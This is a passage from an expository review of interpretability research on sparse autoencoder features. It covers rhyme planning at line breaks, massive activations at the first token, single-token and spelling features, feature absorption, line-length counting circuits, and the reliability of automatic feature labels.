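In May 2026, Ma and Rui tested whether open models plan rhymes in the same way. They used 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the model's state at one position, then tested them on another 200. In all three families, the probes could extract rhyme information at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyming word. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did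 no better than predictions based on how common each token is.

In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, however, the line break had no clear advantage over the first token of the next line. In Gemma-3, its largest accuracy advantage at any layer grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to find out whether the models use this information. They ran two versions of a prompt, with the first line ending in "fright" in one and "fear" in the other, and copied the state at one position from the second run into the first. If the model relies on that position, its next line should rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they copied the states at every layer:

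| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui copied activations one layer at a time, the last word's influence fell sharply around layer 30, and the line break's rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the transfer from the last word to the line break. Copying only the information these heads moved changed the rhyme 57% of the time.

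These percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far larger than the uncertainty. Tokenization does not seem to explain the difference, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also tokenize the comma and line break separately and showed no effect. The other models can still attend to the last word of the first line while they write the second, so a copy at the line break is unnecessary. In those models, a rhyme feature highlighted on a line break would correctly show what the state contains, but not how the model chooses its rhyme.

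Double line breaks may play a similar role for paragraphs. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues patched the activations of the double line break token and found that this transferred significant information about the context of the following paragraph. Some of that information could be the topic of the text so far, which would also influence what comes next, rather than a plan for the new paragraph. Either way, many displays would hide activations on this token because they remove blank lines.

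### What a full stop can hold

At a full stop, the model has access to the complete sentence for the first time. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much of the sentence the model's state at the full stop contains. For each of seven open models, they trained decoders to reproduce the preceding text from that state alone. They counted an output as correct only if it matched the original word for word.

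For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were right every time, at all five layers that McCoy and colleagues examined in each model. They typically rebuilt more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of sentences with more varied grammar. The results for lists and varied sentences are stronger evidence than the perfect score, because the sentences behind that score all follow one template with 80 occupations and 16 verbs, which allows only about 100,000 combinations. However, a decoder can extract information that the model never uses.

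Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether models depend on the states at punctuation tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" In one experiment they set the states at full stops and question marks to zero, and in another they set all the other states to zero. The punctuation is necessary if accuracy collapses in the first experiment, and sufficient if accuracy stays high in the second.

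Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of 24 in the DeepSeek model and in none in Gemma. Part of the GPT-2 result probably reflects the question mark's position at the end of the example prompt, which is the natural place for the model to form its answer whatever the final token is.

The full stops themselves influenced some models' answers. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop with one from a different prompt and asked about the fact in that other prompt. At layer 4, the DeepSeek model answered according to the other prompt about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but was very small in Gemma.

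Removing punctuation from the text can also hurt a model's performance. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that deleting commas, articles and other minor words lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and BABILong-4k, a test with long texts. Scores fell even when they deleted only irrelevant tokens. Some of the loss may occur because the remaining text is unlike most of the models' training text.

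There also seem to be features for punctuation itself. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps the features of SmolLM2, a small open model. According to their automatic labels, one feature responds to full stops and ellipses at the ends of sentences, and another responds to sentence boundaries more generally. A language model wrote each label from 16 examples, and nobody has tested these two labels. The examples alone can mislead, because a feature for legal language that is strongest at the ends of sentences would also produce a list of highlighted full stops. The full stops that aren't highlighted are more informative, because a feature for full stops should fire on nearly every full stop, while a feature for legal language should skip those in recipes.

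### Unusually large values at the first token

A feature can activate very strongly on the first token for reasons unrelated to the token's meaning. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries in the model's state are thousands of times larger than the rest. These "massive activations" are raw numbers in the state, not feature activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,000, while the median entry is about 0.2. A short sentence has at most four massive activations among roughly 40,000 entries, and they occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token, and in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

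These values affect a feature through its encoder weights. With a weight of 0.01, an entry of 0.2 adds 0.002 to the match, and an entry of 2,000 adds 20. A feature that normally peaks at 5 could then exceed 20 on the first token of every text. GPT-2 is often run without a start marker, so the first token is an ordinary word that differs between excerpts. The feature's list of strongest examples would then be words that share only their position.

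The large entries are nearly the same for every text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model could no longer predict text, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the model uses these entries as a built-in constant, stored at the first token because every text has one, and at full stops because these carry little meaning that could be lost.

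*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026) explains how the huge values arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This turns its state towards a direction that one or two early MLP blocks amplify enormously. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced huge values when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can produce them in the same way because they attend mainly to themselves in the early layers.

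Before each later block, the model divides every entry of the state by the same number, which reflects the state's overall size. This brings the huge entries down to moderate values and shrinks the others to almost nothing, so later blocks receive almost the same input from every affected position, whatever the token was. Information about a whole sentence could still survive at its full stop, because the huge values take up only a few entries. McCoy and colleagues adjusted every entry to a common scale before decoding the sentence, so they could have read it from the other entries.

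The position of the large values can also depend on how a tool prepares the text. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop, but they move to the start marker if the text begins with one. The same full stop could therefore be dark in one tool and plain in another that adds a start marker.

### Why many pipelines drop the first position

Sparse autoencoders learn by reducing their squared error, so a few enormous states can dominate training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variation in a model's states lies along a single direction, and how much still does after dropping certain positions:

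| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position almost eliminates the problem in GPT-2, and in Llama when the text has a start marker. It barely helps in Pythia or Qwen, presumably because other positions also have very large values. In Gemma, padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long, probably explains the difference between the last two columns. If the padding comes first, the start marker is no longer at position zero, so code that drops position zero doesn't remove the marker.

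*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) documents this practice for a release of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The team did not train on start markers, end markers or padding. For the chat version of the model, they also left out the fixed opening of the user's turn, because its tokens have much larger states and are the same in every document. Delisle and Tan report that Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope also exclude these special tokens, and that Qwen Scope filters out unusually large states wherever they occur.

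An autoencoder trained this way can still compute activations at the excluded positions, but those activations mean little. Delisle and Tan trained an autoencoder for GPT-2 without the largest states. Its error was about 9% of the total variation on ordinary tokens, the same as with normal training, but about 3.5 times the total variation on all tokens, which is worse than always guessing the average state. A dark highlight on the start marker from such an autoencoder is most likely an artefact.

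### Display rules

A display should draw a symbol wherever a feature is active on whitespace. Symbols for other whitespace can stay hidden until the reader asks for them, because marking every space would make the text hard to read. A long run of spaces can be shown as one symbol with a count, such as ␣×15, so that deeper indentation doesn't create a larger highlight. The display should still start a new line after ↵, so that poems and code keep their shape. An outline around `,↵` shows that the comma and the line break share one activation.

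A language model that writes automatic labels can misinterpret symbols added to the text. Marcílio-Jr and Eler put double angle brackets around the active tokens and explained them in the prompt, but some of the labels describe the brackets as part of the text. The label for a feature that responds to "click" adds that the word is "often highlighted". For labelling, it is probably safer to use the original text and write line breaks in a standard form such as `\n` rather than as ↵. Any label that mentions the markup needs checking.

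Special tokens belong in a separate row of labelled boxes before the text, where readers can see their activations on their own colour scale. These activations should not affect the text's colour scale or the ranking of examples. If the autoencoder's training excluded a position, the display can hatch it or colour it grey, because white would suggest an activation of zero and the position has no meaningful value.

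A tool can detect active tokens missing from the display by comparing the number in its data with the number it has drawn. If the numbers differ, it should list the missing tokens beside the excerpt, for example "start marker: 22.0, not shown in text". The same check finds active tokens lost to stripped indentation, collapsed blank lines and line breaks with no width.

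## Features that respond to tokenization, spelling or character position

Some features respond to how the tokenizer split the text, which letters a token contains, or where the token falls in the line. Colouring words by activation doesn't show any of these properties, so most readers will instead look for a meaning that the words share.

A feature might be active whenever a line has reached 26 to 29 characters. In the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, a display of its activations would colour "years", "this", "in" and "proposition", one in each of the first four lines. Nobody could work out the rule from these words, even though the colouring would be correct.

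### Features for one token

In small dictionaries for their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found many features that fire strongly on a single token, seemingly wherever it occurs. One responds to `␣P` at the start of a word, as in `␣P` | `attern`. In each highlighted word, the tokenizer has split off the initial P. If the tokenizer keeps a common word such as "Paris" whole, that word doesn't contain the token `␣P`, so the feature has no reason to fire there. Readers who see only the highlights could therefore mistake it for a feature that responds to any word beginning with P.

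Features that respond to a single token, such as `␣P`, looked like a bug at first, because a model can learn which tokens usually follow `␣P` without using its MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues think that the model really has many directions for `␣P` in different contexts, and that a small dictionary combines them into one feature. Larger dictionaries did contain separate `␣P` features for different contexts. A feature that activates on the same token in every context may therefore partly reflect the size of the dictionary.

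Their base64 features are a subtler case. Base64 is a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and it looks like random text. The dictionary of 512 features has one feature for it, which seems to fire on every base64 token. The dictionary of 4,096 features has three. One of them, A/1/2357, fires mostly on letters, and another, A/1/2364, fires mostly on digits. A reader could correctly label the second "digits in base64" without seeing why the model would treat digits separately. The probable reason is the tokenizer:

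1. When "8" and "9" are adjacent, the tokenizer merges them into the single token `89`.
2. It therefore cuts "Bq89mp" into `Bq` | `89` | `mp`, and never into `Bq` | `8` | `9` | `mp`.
3. If the current token is a lone `8`, the next character can't be a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two.
4. The model can lower the probability of a digit after `8`, even if the underlying string is random.

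The evidence comes from the features' effects on the model's next prediction. Both features raise the probability of largely the same tokens, but the digit feature raises the probability of digits much less. A scatter plot can show each vocabulary token as a point, with the two features' effects on its score as coordinates. Most points lie near the diagonal, while the digits lie well to one side.

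Bricken and colleagues found no obvious rule for the third base64 feature, A/1/1544, until they noticed that it responds particularly to the token `ICAgICAg`, which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded the strongest examples for all three features, and only those for A/1/1544 contained readable text, a difference that colouring the encoded characters could not have shown.

### How many features follow tokens

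Features of this kind may make up a large part of some dictionaries. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of GPT-2 small autoencoders mainly rebuild the model's state for common single tokens. For common pairs of tokens, the estimate is almost 70%. They also inspected the first 21 features at layer 8 by hand. Nine responded to a single token or word, including "Pier", "told", "example" and the fragment "Ste", and four responded to small collections of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

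Their explanation is that some pairs and triples of tokens occur in the training data millions of times more often than an arbitrary sequence of the same length. The last few tokens also largely determine the model's state, even in deeper layers. An autoencoder can therefore reduce its error most easily by memorising common short sequences.

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The autoencoder adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction of the state:

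$$\hat{x}_t = W_d f(x_t) + b_d + T(\text{token}_t)$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction, and $T$ is the table. Each token's entry starts as the state the model produces when the token follows only a start marker, and training then adjusts it. Because the table supplies what is typical of "told", the features only have to represent what the context adds. The encoder doesn't use the table, so a display computes activations as before.

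With the table, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token presented alone, and the autoencoders reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. In a blind comparison, the researchers scored features for complexity from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), though they scored only 20 features from each type of autoencoder. The average score rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one type and from 1.7 to 3.0 for the other.

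Even with the table, some features still reflect tokenization. Among the first 25 features of one new autoencoder, two respond to the second token of a word and another responds to a single letter in a Polish word. These features depend on how the tokenizer divides a word, which a table of separate tokens can't represent.

To check whether a feature follows one token, a researcher can run each token in the vocabulary through the model by itself, after a start marker, and plot the activations in descending order. A single-token feature produces one tall bar, with the rest near zero. To see how much context a feature needs, the researcher can take the example with the strongest activation, keep only its last token, then its last two, and so on, and plot the activation against the number of tokens kept. If the first point is near the maximum, the preceding text contributed little.

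Counts of single-token features vary greatly with the definition. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* counts a feature if one token makes up at least 60% of its 20 top-activating tokens and its second-highest activation is at most 70% of its highest. In GPT-2 small, 4,227 features across all twelve layers meet these criteria, but only 364 do if the token must also begin with a space. The other 3,863 respond to tokens without a leading space, which include word fragments and punctuation. The automatic label contains the token for only 64% of the 364 features.

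Autoencoders also differ in how many single-token features they contain. By the strict definition, these features are 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B's autoencoders as in those for Llama-3.1-8B. But the researchers found 2,872 of them in the Llama set with a second method, which compares feature directions with the model's token embeddings, so part of the difference comes from how they detect these features.

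A feature for a single token can come even from a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the automatic labels for features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Tokens still have consistent vectors in a random network, so its autoencoder can find features that fire on particular tokens, and these are easy to label.

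What did separate the two was how widely each feature spread its activation over different tokens. If token $v$ receives a share $p_v$ of the feature's total activation, the spread is the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but generally stayed low in the random ones. A plot of entropy against layer shows this difference, which highlighted examples and label scores don't show, although high entropy alone doesn't prove that a feature represents anything abstract.

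### First letters, and the words they miss

Some features respond to a token's first letter. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for these features in Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model prompts that ask for a word's first letter, trained a linear probe for each letter, and picked the autoencoder feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

Two features at layer 0 respond to the letter L, one to lowercase and one to uppercase. The strongest examples for the lowercase feature include the "la" in the middle of the Balkan word "naplaćuje" and the "li" at the end of the name "Søli". In both cases the highlighted token starts with L, although the word does not. A reader who saw only these examples would more likely think the feature responds to foreign words or syllables than to spelling.

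Features like these also fail to fire on some tokens that fit the rule. Feature 6510 at layer 3 appears to reliably detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on `␣short`, even though the model can spell that word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fires instead.

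Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. Feature 1085 has taken over the information that "short" begins with S. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as feature 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly on `␣short` as 6510 does on other tokens, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the model's state. Switching it off made the model much worse at naming the first letter. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that matches the S probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

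The cause is the training penalty on total activation. Suppose the state at `␣short` is $s + h$, where $s$ stands for "starts with S", $h$ stands for "short", and the two are perpendicular with length 1. An autoencoder can represent this state in two ways:

| Representation | Features active | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features for $s$ and $h$ | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One feature pointing along $s + h$ | 1 | $\sqrt{2}$ ≈ 1.41 |

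Both options reconstruct the state perfectly, but the combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. It works only if the general S feature stays off at `␣short`, so training suppresses the S feature on that token. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the autoencoder's general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

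They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It is more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure counts a case only if the letter's main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly accounts for the model's answer, so it probably underestimates absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also counts partial cases, in which the main features are active but supply too little of the letter's direction. It extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

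A highlight can be missing for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes autoencoders with so few active features that even the best features for a letter fire on only 9% to 70% of its words, and no other feature covers the rest. These dictionaries have no feature for the letter, although the highlighted examples could easily lead a reader to think they do.

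Newer training methods reduce absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder rebuilds the state several times, first with a small set of features and then with larger sets that include it. The small set can't contain a feature for every word, so its features must be more general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports substantially less absorption with this method on Gemma-2-2B, although some problems with these dictionaries remain. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope 2, the public release for Gemma 3, uses it.

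Absorption is easier to find by plotting the feature's activation on every token that starts with S than by reading highlighted examples, which come only from places where the feature fired. The exceptions appear as zeros among high values. Adding the other features active on those tokens to the plot, as Chanin and colleagues did for `␣short`, shows whether one of them has taken over.

### Where spelling information can be found

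A feature for a letter could in principle fire on the word itself or only later, when the model reads a question about spelling. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested these cases separately in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some linear probes on the states at a word's own tokens in a sentence with no question about the word, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." They trained others on the states at the end of a question about the word's letters, just before the model answers.

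Probes can succeed by shortcuts, because long words contain more letters and some letters are very common. Acharya and colleagues therefore compared each probe with the best prediction they could make from simple facts about the word, such as its length or the set of letters in it. They counted only the accuracy above that baseline:

| Property | Above the baseline at the word's own tokens | Share of this already in the token embedding |
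|---|---|---|
| First letter | in all 16 models | 53–56% |
| Last letter | in all 16 models | 69–73% |
| Most frequent letter | in all 16 models | 75–82% |
| Word length | essentially no | – |

A feature for a word's letters can therefore fire in ordinary prose, even when the task doesn't involve spelling. Whether it is better to read the feature from the word's last token or from the average over all its tokens depends on the letter. For the last letter, probes on the last token beat the baseline by 31 percentage points, compared with 18 for probes on the average. For the first letter and the most frequent letter, the average worked better. A display that uses only each word's last token would suit some spelling features but represent others less well.

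Asking a question adds more information at the answer position, mainly in the later half of the network, and the amount added grows with model size. For the last letter, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B beat the baseline by 26 points at the answer position and 31 at the word. For the much larger phi-4, the margins were 43 and 34 points. About 70% of the effect of asking appeared only when the question was about the last letter rather than another property of the spelling. In a large model, a highlight on the "is" that ends such a question may therefore reflect the letters of an earlier word.

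Some of these results may reflect token identity more than spelling. Acharya and colleagues tested the probes on new words, but a new word can end in a token that the probe saw in training. If the probe had learned that words ending in the token "ing" end in G, it would get "jumping" right even if it had learned nothing general about letters. They acknowledge this problem and suggest also keeping the training and test tokens separate. They don't show that the models use the spelling information the probes detect.

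An informative plot of probing results shows how far probe accuracy exceeds the baseline at each layer, with one line for the word position and another for the answer position. For a single feature, a researcher can plot average activation separately by first letter and by last letter, using many different tokens for each letter. If one token accounts for all the activation in the bar for G, the feature probably responds to that token rather than to the letter.

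### Counting characters along a line

Much of the text that models train on, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters are already on it, but its input is token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped a varied collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

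The researchers searched a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten whose average activation changed smoothly with the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over its own range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so about two features are active at most positions. For example, one fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. The ranges are wider further along the line, which makes the count less precise there.

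The count comes from adding up token lengths. Several attention heads in the first layer use the last line break as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the break. Further along, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, until the break is too far back to receive any. How much attention the break receives therefore gives a rough idea of how many tokens the line contains, and the head multiplies this by the average token length of about four characters. If a head attends only to the break for $s$ tokens and then covers up to $r$ recent tokens, its rough estimates are

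$$4s \;\text{ while it attends only to the break}, \qquad 4(s + r) \;\text{ once the break is out of range}$$

With $s = 4$ and $r = 8$, these are 16 and 48 characters. The head then adjusts the estimate upwards if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and downwards if they are shorter. One head gives only a coarse count, but different heads change over at different distances, and their sum gives a much finer count. The outputs of five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variation in the true count. Eleven heads, including some from the second layer that refine the first estimate, explain 97%.

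A counting feature's activation depends on the number of characters since the last line break, so the calculation can't be seen in any single word. The same word has different activations at 10 and at 45 characters, and different words at 45 characters have similar ones. Most web pages also obscure the pattern because they wrap text to fit the window and use fonts whose letters differ in width. In a display with the original line breaks and a monospaced font, the feature's highlights would form a vertical band down the page.

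A counting feature appears as a smooth hill when its average activation is plotted against the number of characters since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues report that they had seen dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, but that browsing examples did not make the differences clear. The features' roles became clear only in tests on specially prepared text.

Two experiments suggest that the model uses the character count. In one, a line with a 50-character limit had reached 42 characters, and the next word was "aluminum". The word needed ten more characters, including its full stop and the space before it, so the model predicted a line break. Replacing the part of the state that represents the count with its average value for other counts changed this prediction. In the other experiment, the researchers inserted "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes,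 without changing the length of the line. Some counting heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, which disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

Other features combine the count with other information. Some fire on line breaks, depending on the width of the line that just ended. Others fire only when the next word is too long for the remaining space. In the aluminum example, a feature of this kind would colour the last word before the break, although its activation depends on a word that hasn't appeared yet. Because the activation depends on two quantities, Gurnee and colleagues plotted it on a grid, with the remaining characters on one axis, the length of the next token on the other, and average activation as the colour. The feature is active only where the token doesn't fit.

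They also found features in the first layer for the lengths of individual tokens. Some common tokens activate none of these features, and the researchers suspect that features for those tokens have absorbed the length information. Acharya and colleagues found almost no word-length information at the word itself, but the two findings may not conflict, because Acharya and colleagues measured whole words in different models and their baseline already uses the set of letters in a word, which predicts its length quite well.

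### The same features in open models

In February 2026, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated much of this work on models that anyone can inspect. The researchers took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and gave each token a position equal to the number of characters since the last break.

They first needed a definition of a line break that works for every tokenizer, so they count any token whose text contains at least one newline character. A prediction is correct if the model's top choice is such a token where the wrapped text has a break. To measure how strongly a model expects a break, they add up the probabilities of all such tokens. This definition makes tokenizers comparable, but accuracy is measured only where a break belongs, so predicting breaks too often would not lower a model's score.

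They then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the position. The table gives the best layer for each model and the share of variation in position that the probe explained there ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect):

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 62.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | – |
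| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 63.9–75.1% (Gemma-3 family) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 12.3–19.7% (GPT-2 family) |

Model size explains little of this. GPT-2 XL predicts 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from how much formatted text each model was trained on, but did not test this. The probe results don't match behaviour closely either. Position is slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model predicts far fewer breaks. Gemma-3 predicts breaks well although the probe does poorly on it, perhaps because its count follows a curve that a linear probe fits badly.

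In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a similar probe already explained 98.5% of the variation after the second layer. In the open models, the best layer always came after the first two. As in Haiku, the average states for successive positions formed a smooth curve. Three dimensions captured 94% to 98% of the variation in these averages in every model except GPT-2, where the figure was 79%.

To find individual features, the researchers used public autoencoders for Llama3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. They averaged each feature's activation at each position from 0 to 149 and ranked the features by how much this average varied. Ranking by correlation with position would have missed many of these features, because a feature that rises and then falls can have a correlation near zero. Feature 126269 in Llama peaks near position 62, and feature 44341 in Gemma-2 peaks near 69. The peaks of the 20 highest-ranked features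 cover almost the whole line in all three models, though GPT-2's curves are less clean and their peaks cluster towards the ends.

When the researchers kept only the part of each average state that lies in the directions of the selected features, the result also preserved most of the curve for Llama and Gemma-2. The gaps from the original were larger for GPT-2.

The automatic labels for these features often sounded plausible but missed that the features track position. The language model that writes the labels receives no count of the characters before the highlighted words on their line, and a short excerpt may not even include the last line break.

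Even the activation curves don't show whether feature 126269 tracks the distance from the start of the line or the space remaining, because every line had the same width. At position 62 of a 150-character line, 88 characters always remain. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the width. Repeating the plot for the open models with 100-character lines would also separate them. A feature that tracks distance from the start would still peak near 62, while one that tracks the remaining space would peak near 12.

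## Testing a highlight and the label written from it

Most automatic labels, including those that missed the character-counting features, come from a few highlighted words in short excerpts, so any error in the highlighting carries over to the label.

### From marked excerpts to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source pipeline that several later studies adapt. For each feature, it works as follows:

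1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where the feature is active.
2. Choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens that each contain an active token.
3. Put the active tokens between the delimiters << and >>, and list their activations after each excerpt.
4. Ask a language model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of what the excerpts have in common.

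If a feature fires on the last piece of "Libertarian", the labelling model might receive `the Libert<<arian>> candidate`, followed by `("arian", 8)`. Consecutive active tokens share one pair of delimiters.

Listing the activations helps very little, raising the median of one label score from 0.75 to 0.76. The choice of excerpts can matter much more. For one feature, the 40 strongest excerpts led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the feature's whole range of activations led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this label scored far better. The feature probably responds to the letters "buff", which the strongest excerpts alone would not reveal. But weak activations can obscure a pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest excerpts led to a good label, while a random sample led to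 a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance.

Paulo and colleagues score each label by giving it to a language model along with new excerpts. In detection scoring, the model predicts whether each excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both, and the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Fuzzing scores agreed with human ratings better than detection scores did.

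The two scores can differ widely. One label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label described the marked tokens, such as "is", well enough to recognise correct marks, but "is" also occurs in many sentences where the feature is inactive.

A wrong label can also do well on both. Suppose a feature fires only on "Libertarian", but its label is "words ending in -arian". The scoring model would accept every correct mark on `arian`. The label wrongly predicts that the feature also fires on "vegetarian", but if only one inactive excerpt in 5,000 contains such a word, a random sample of 100 has about a 2% chance of including one. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive excerpts can't show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in certain contexts.

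### How labelling has changed

Newer studies vary the excerpts, the marking and the tests. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) keeps the 40 excerpts but lengthens them to 256 tokens, so they are more likely to include a distant cause of the activation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes short excerpts centred on the strongest token, with marks only on tokens above 10% of the feature's highest activation. If that maximum is 20, a word's first piece with an activation of 1.5 stays unmarked. To test the label, a model predicts how strongly each document activates the feature, instead of only whether it does.

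To avoid relying on easy negatives, Delisle and Tan use not only random inactive excerpts but also ones in which another feature with a similar direction fires. They also have two language models test each other's labels. For features that fire on word fragments, a more direct test would use inactive excerpts that contain the same fragment within different words.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use highlighted excerpts. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model's internal state and trains the later layers to describe the feature in words. This avoids delimiters and badly cut excerpts, but someone still has to check the description against text where the feature fires and text where it doesn't.

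### Where tokenization enters

Researchers have documented several labels that name a word when the feature responds to a fragment, or the reverse. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin", so the feature also affects the fragment in the output. Another feature, labelled as responding to "Morocco", also fires on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

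They also found that every coffee-related feature that responds to "cappuccino" fires only on its middle token, "app". Some of these features may well represent coffee. But a labelling model that relied mainly on the marked token could produce a label about phone apps, and a display that used only a word's first or last token would leave "cappuccino" unhighlighted.

A label can also make the opposite error, naming the meaning but missing the spelling. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool to find this and other failures, and three experts used it to sort 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. One expert found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". A separate feature, accurately labeled "references to 'state'", fires on that word. The expert noticed the exception only by comparing the two features.

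It is hard to say how common such failures are. The experts' totals for labels that missed a shared spelling pattern were 70, 1,187 and 820, but each expert had identified only three to six of these labels by hand, and a classifier extrapolated the rest. One expert remarked that spelling patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

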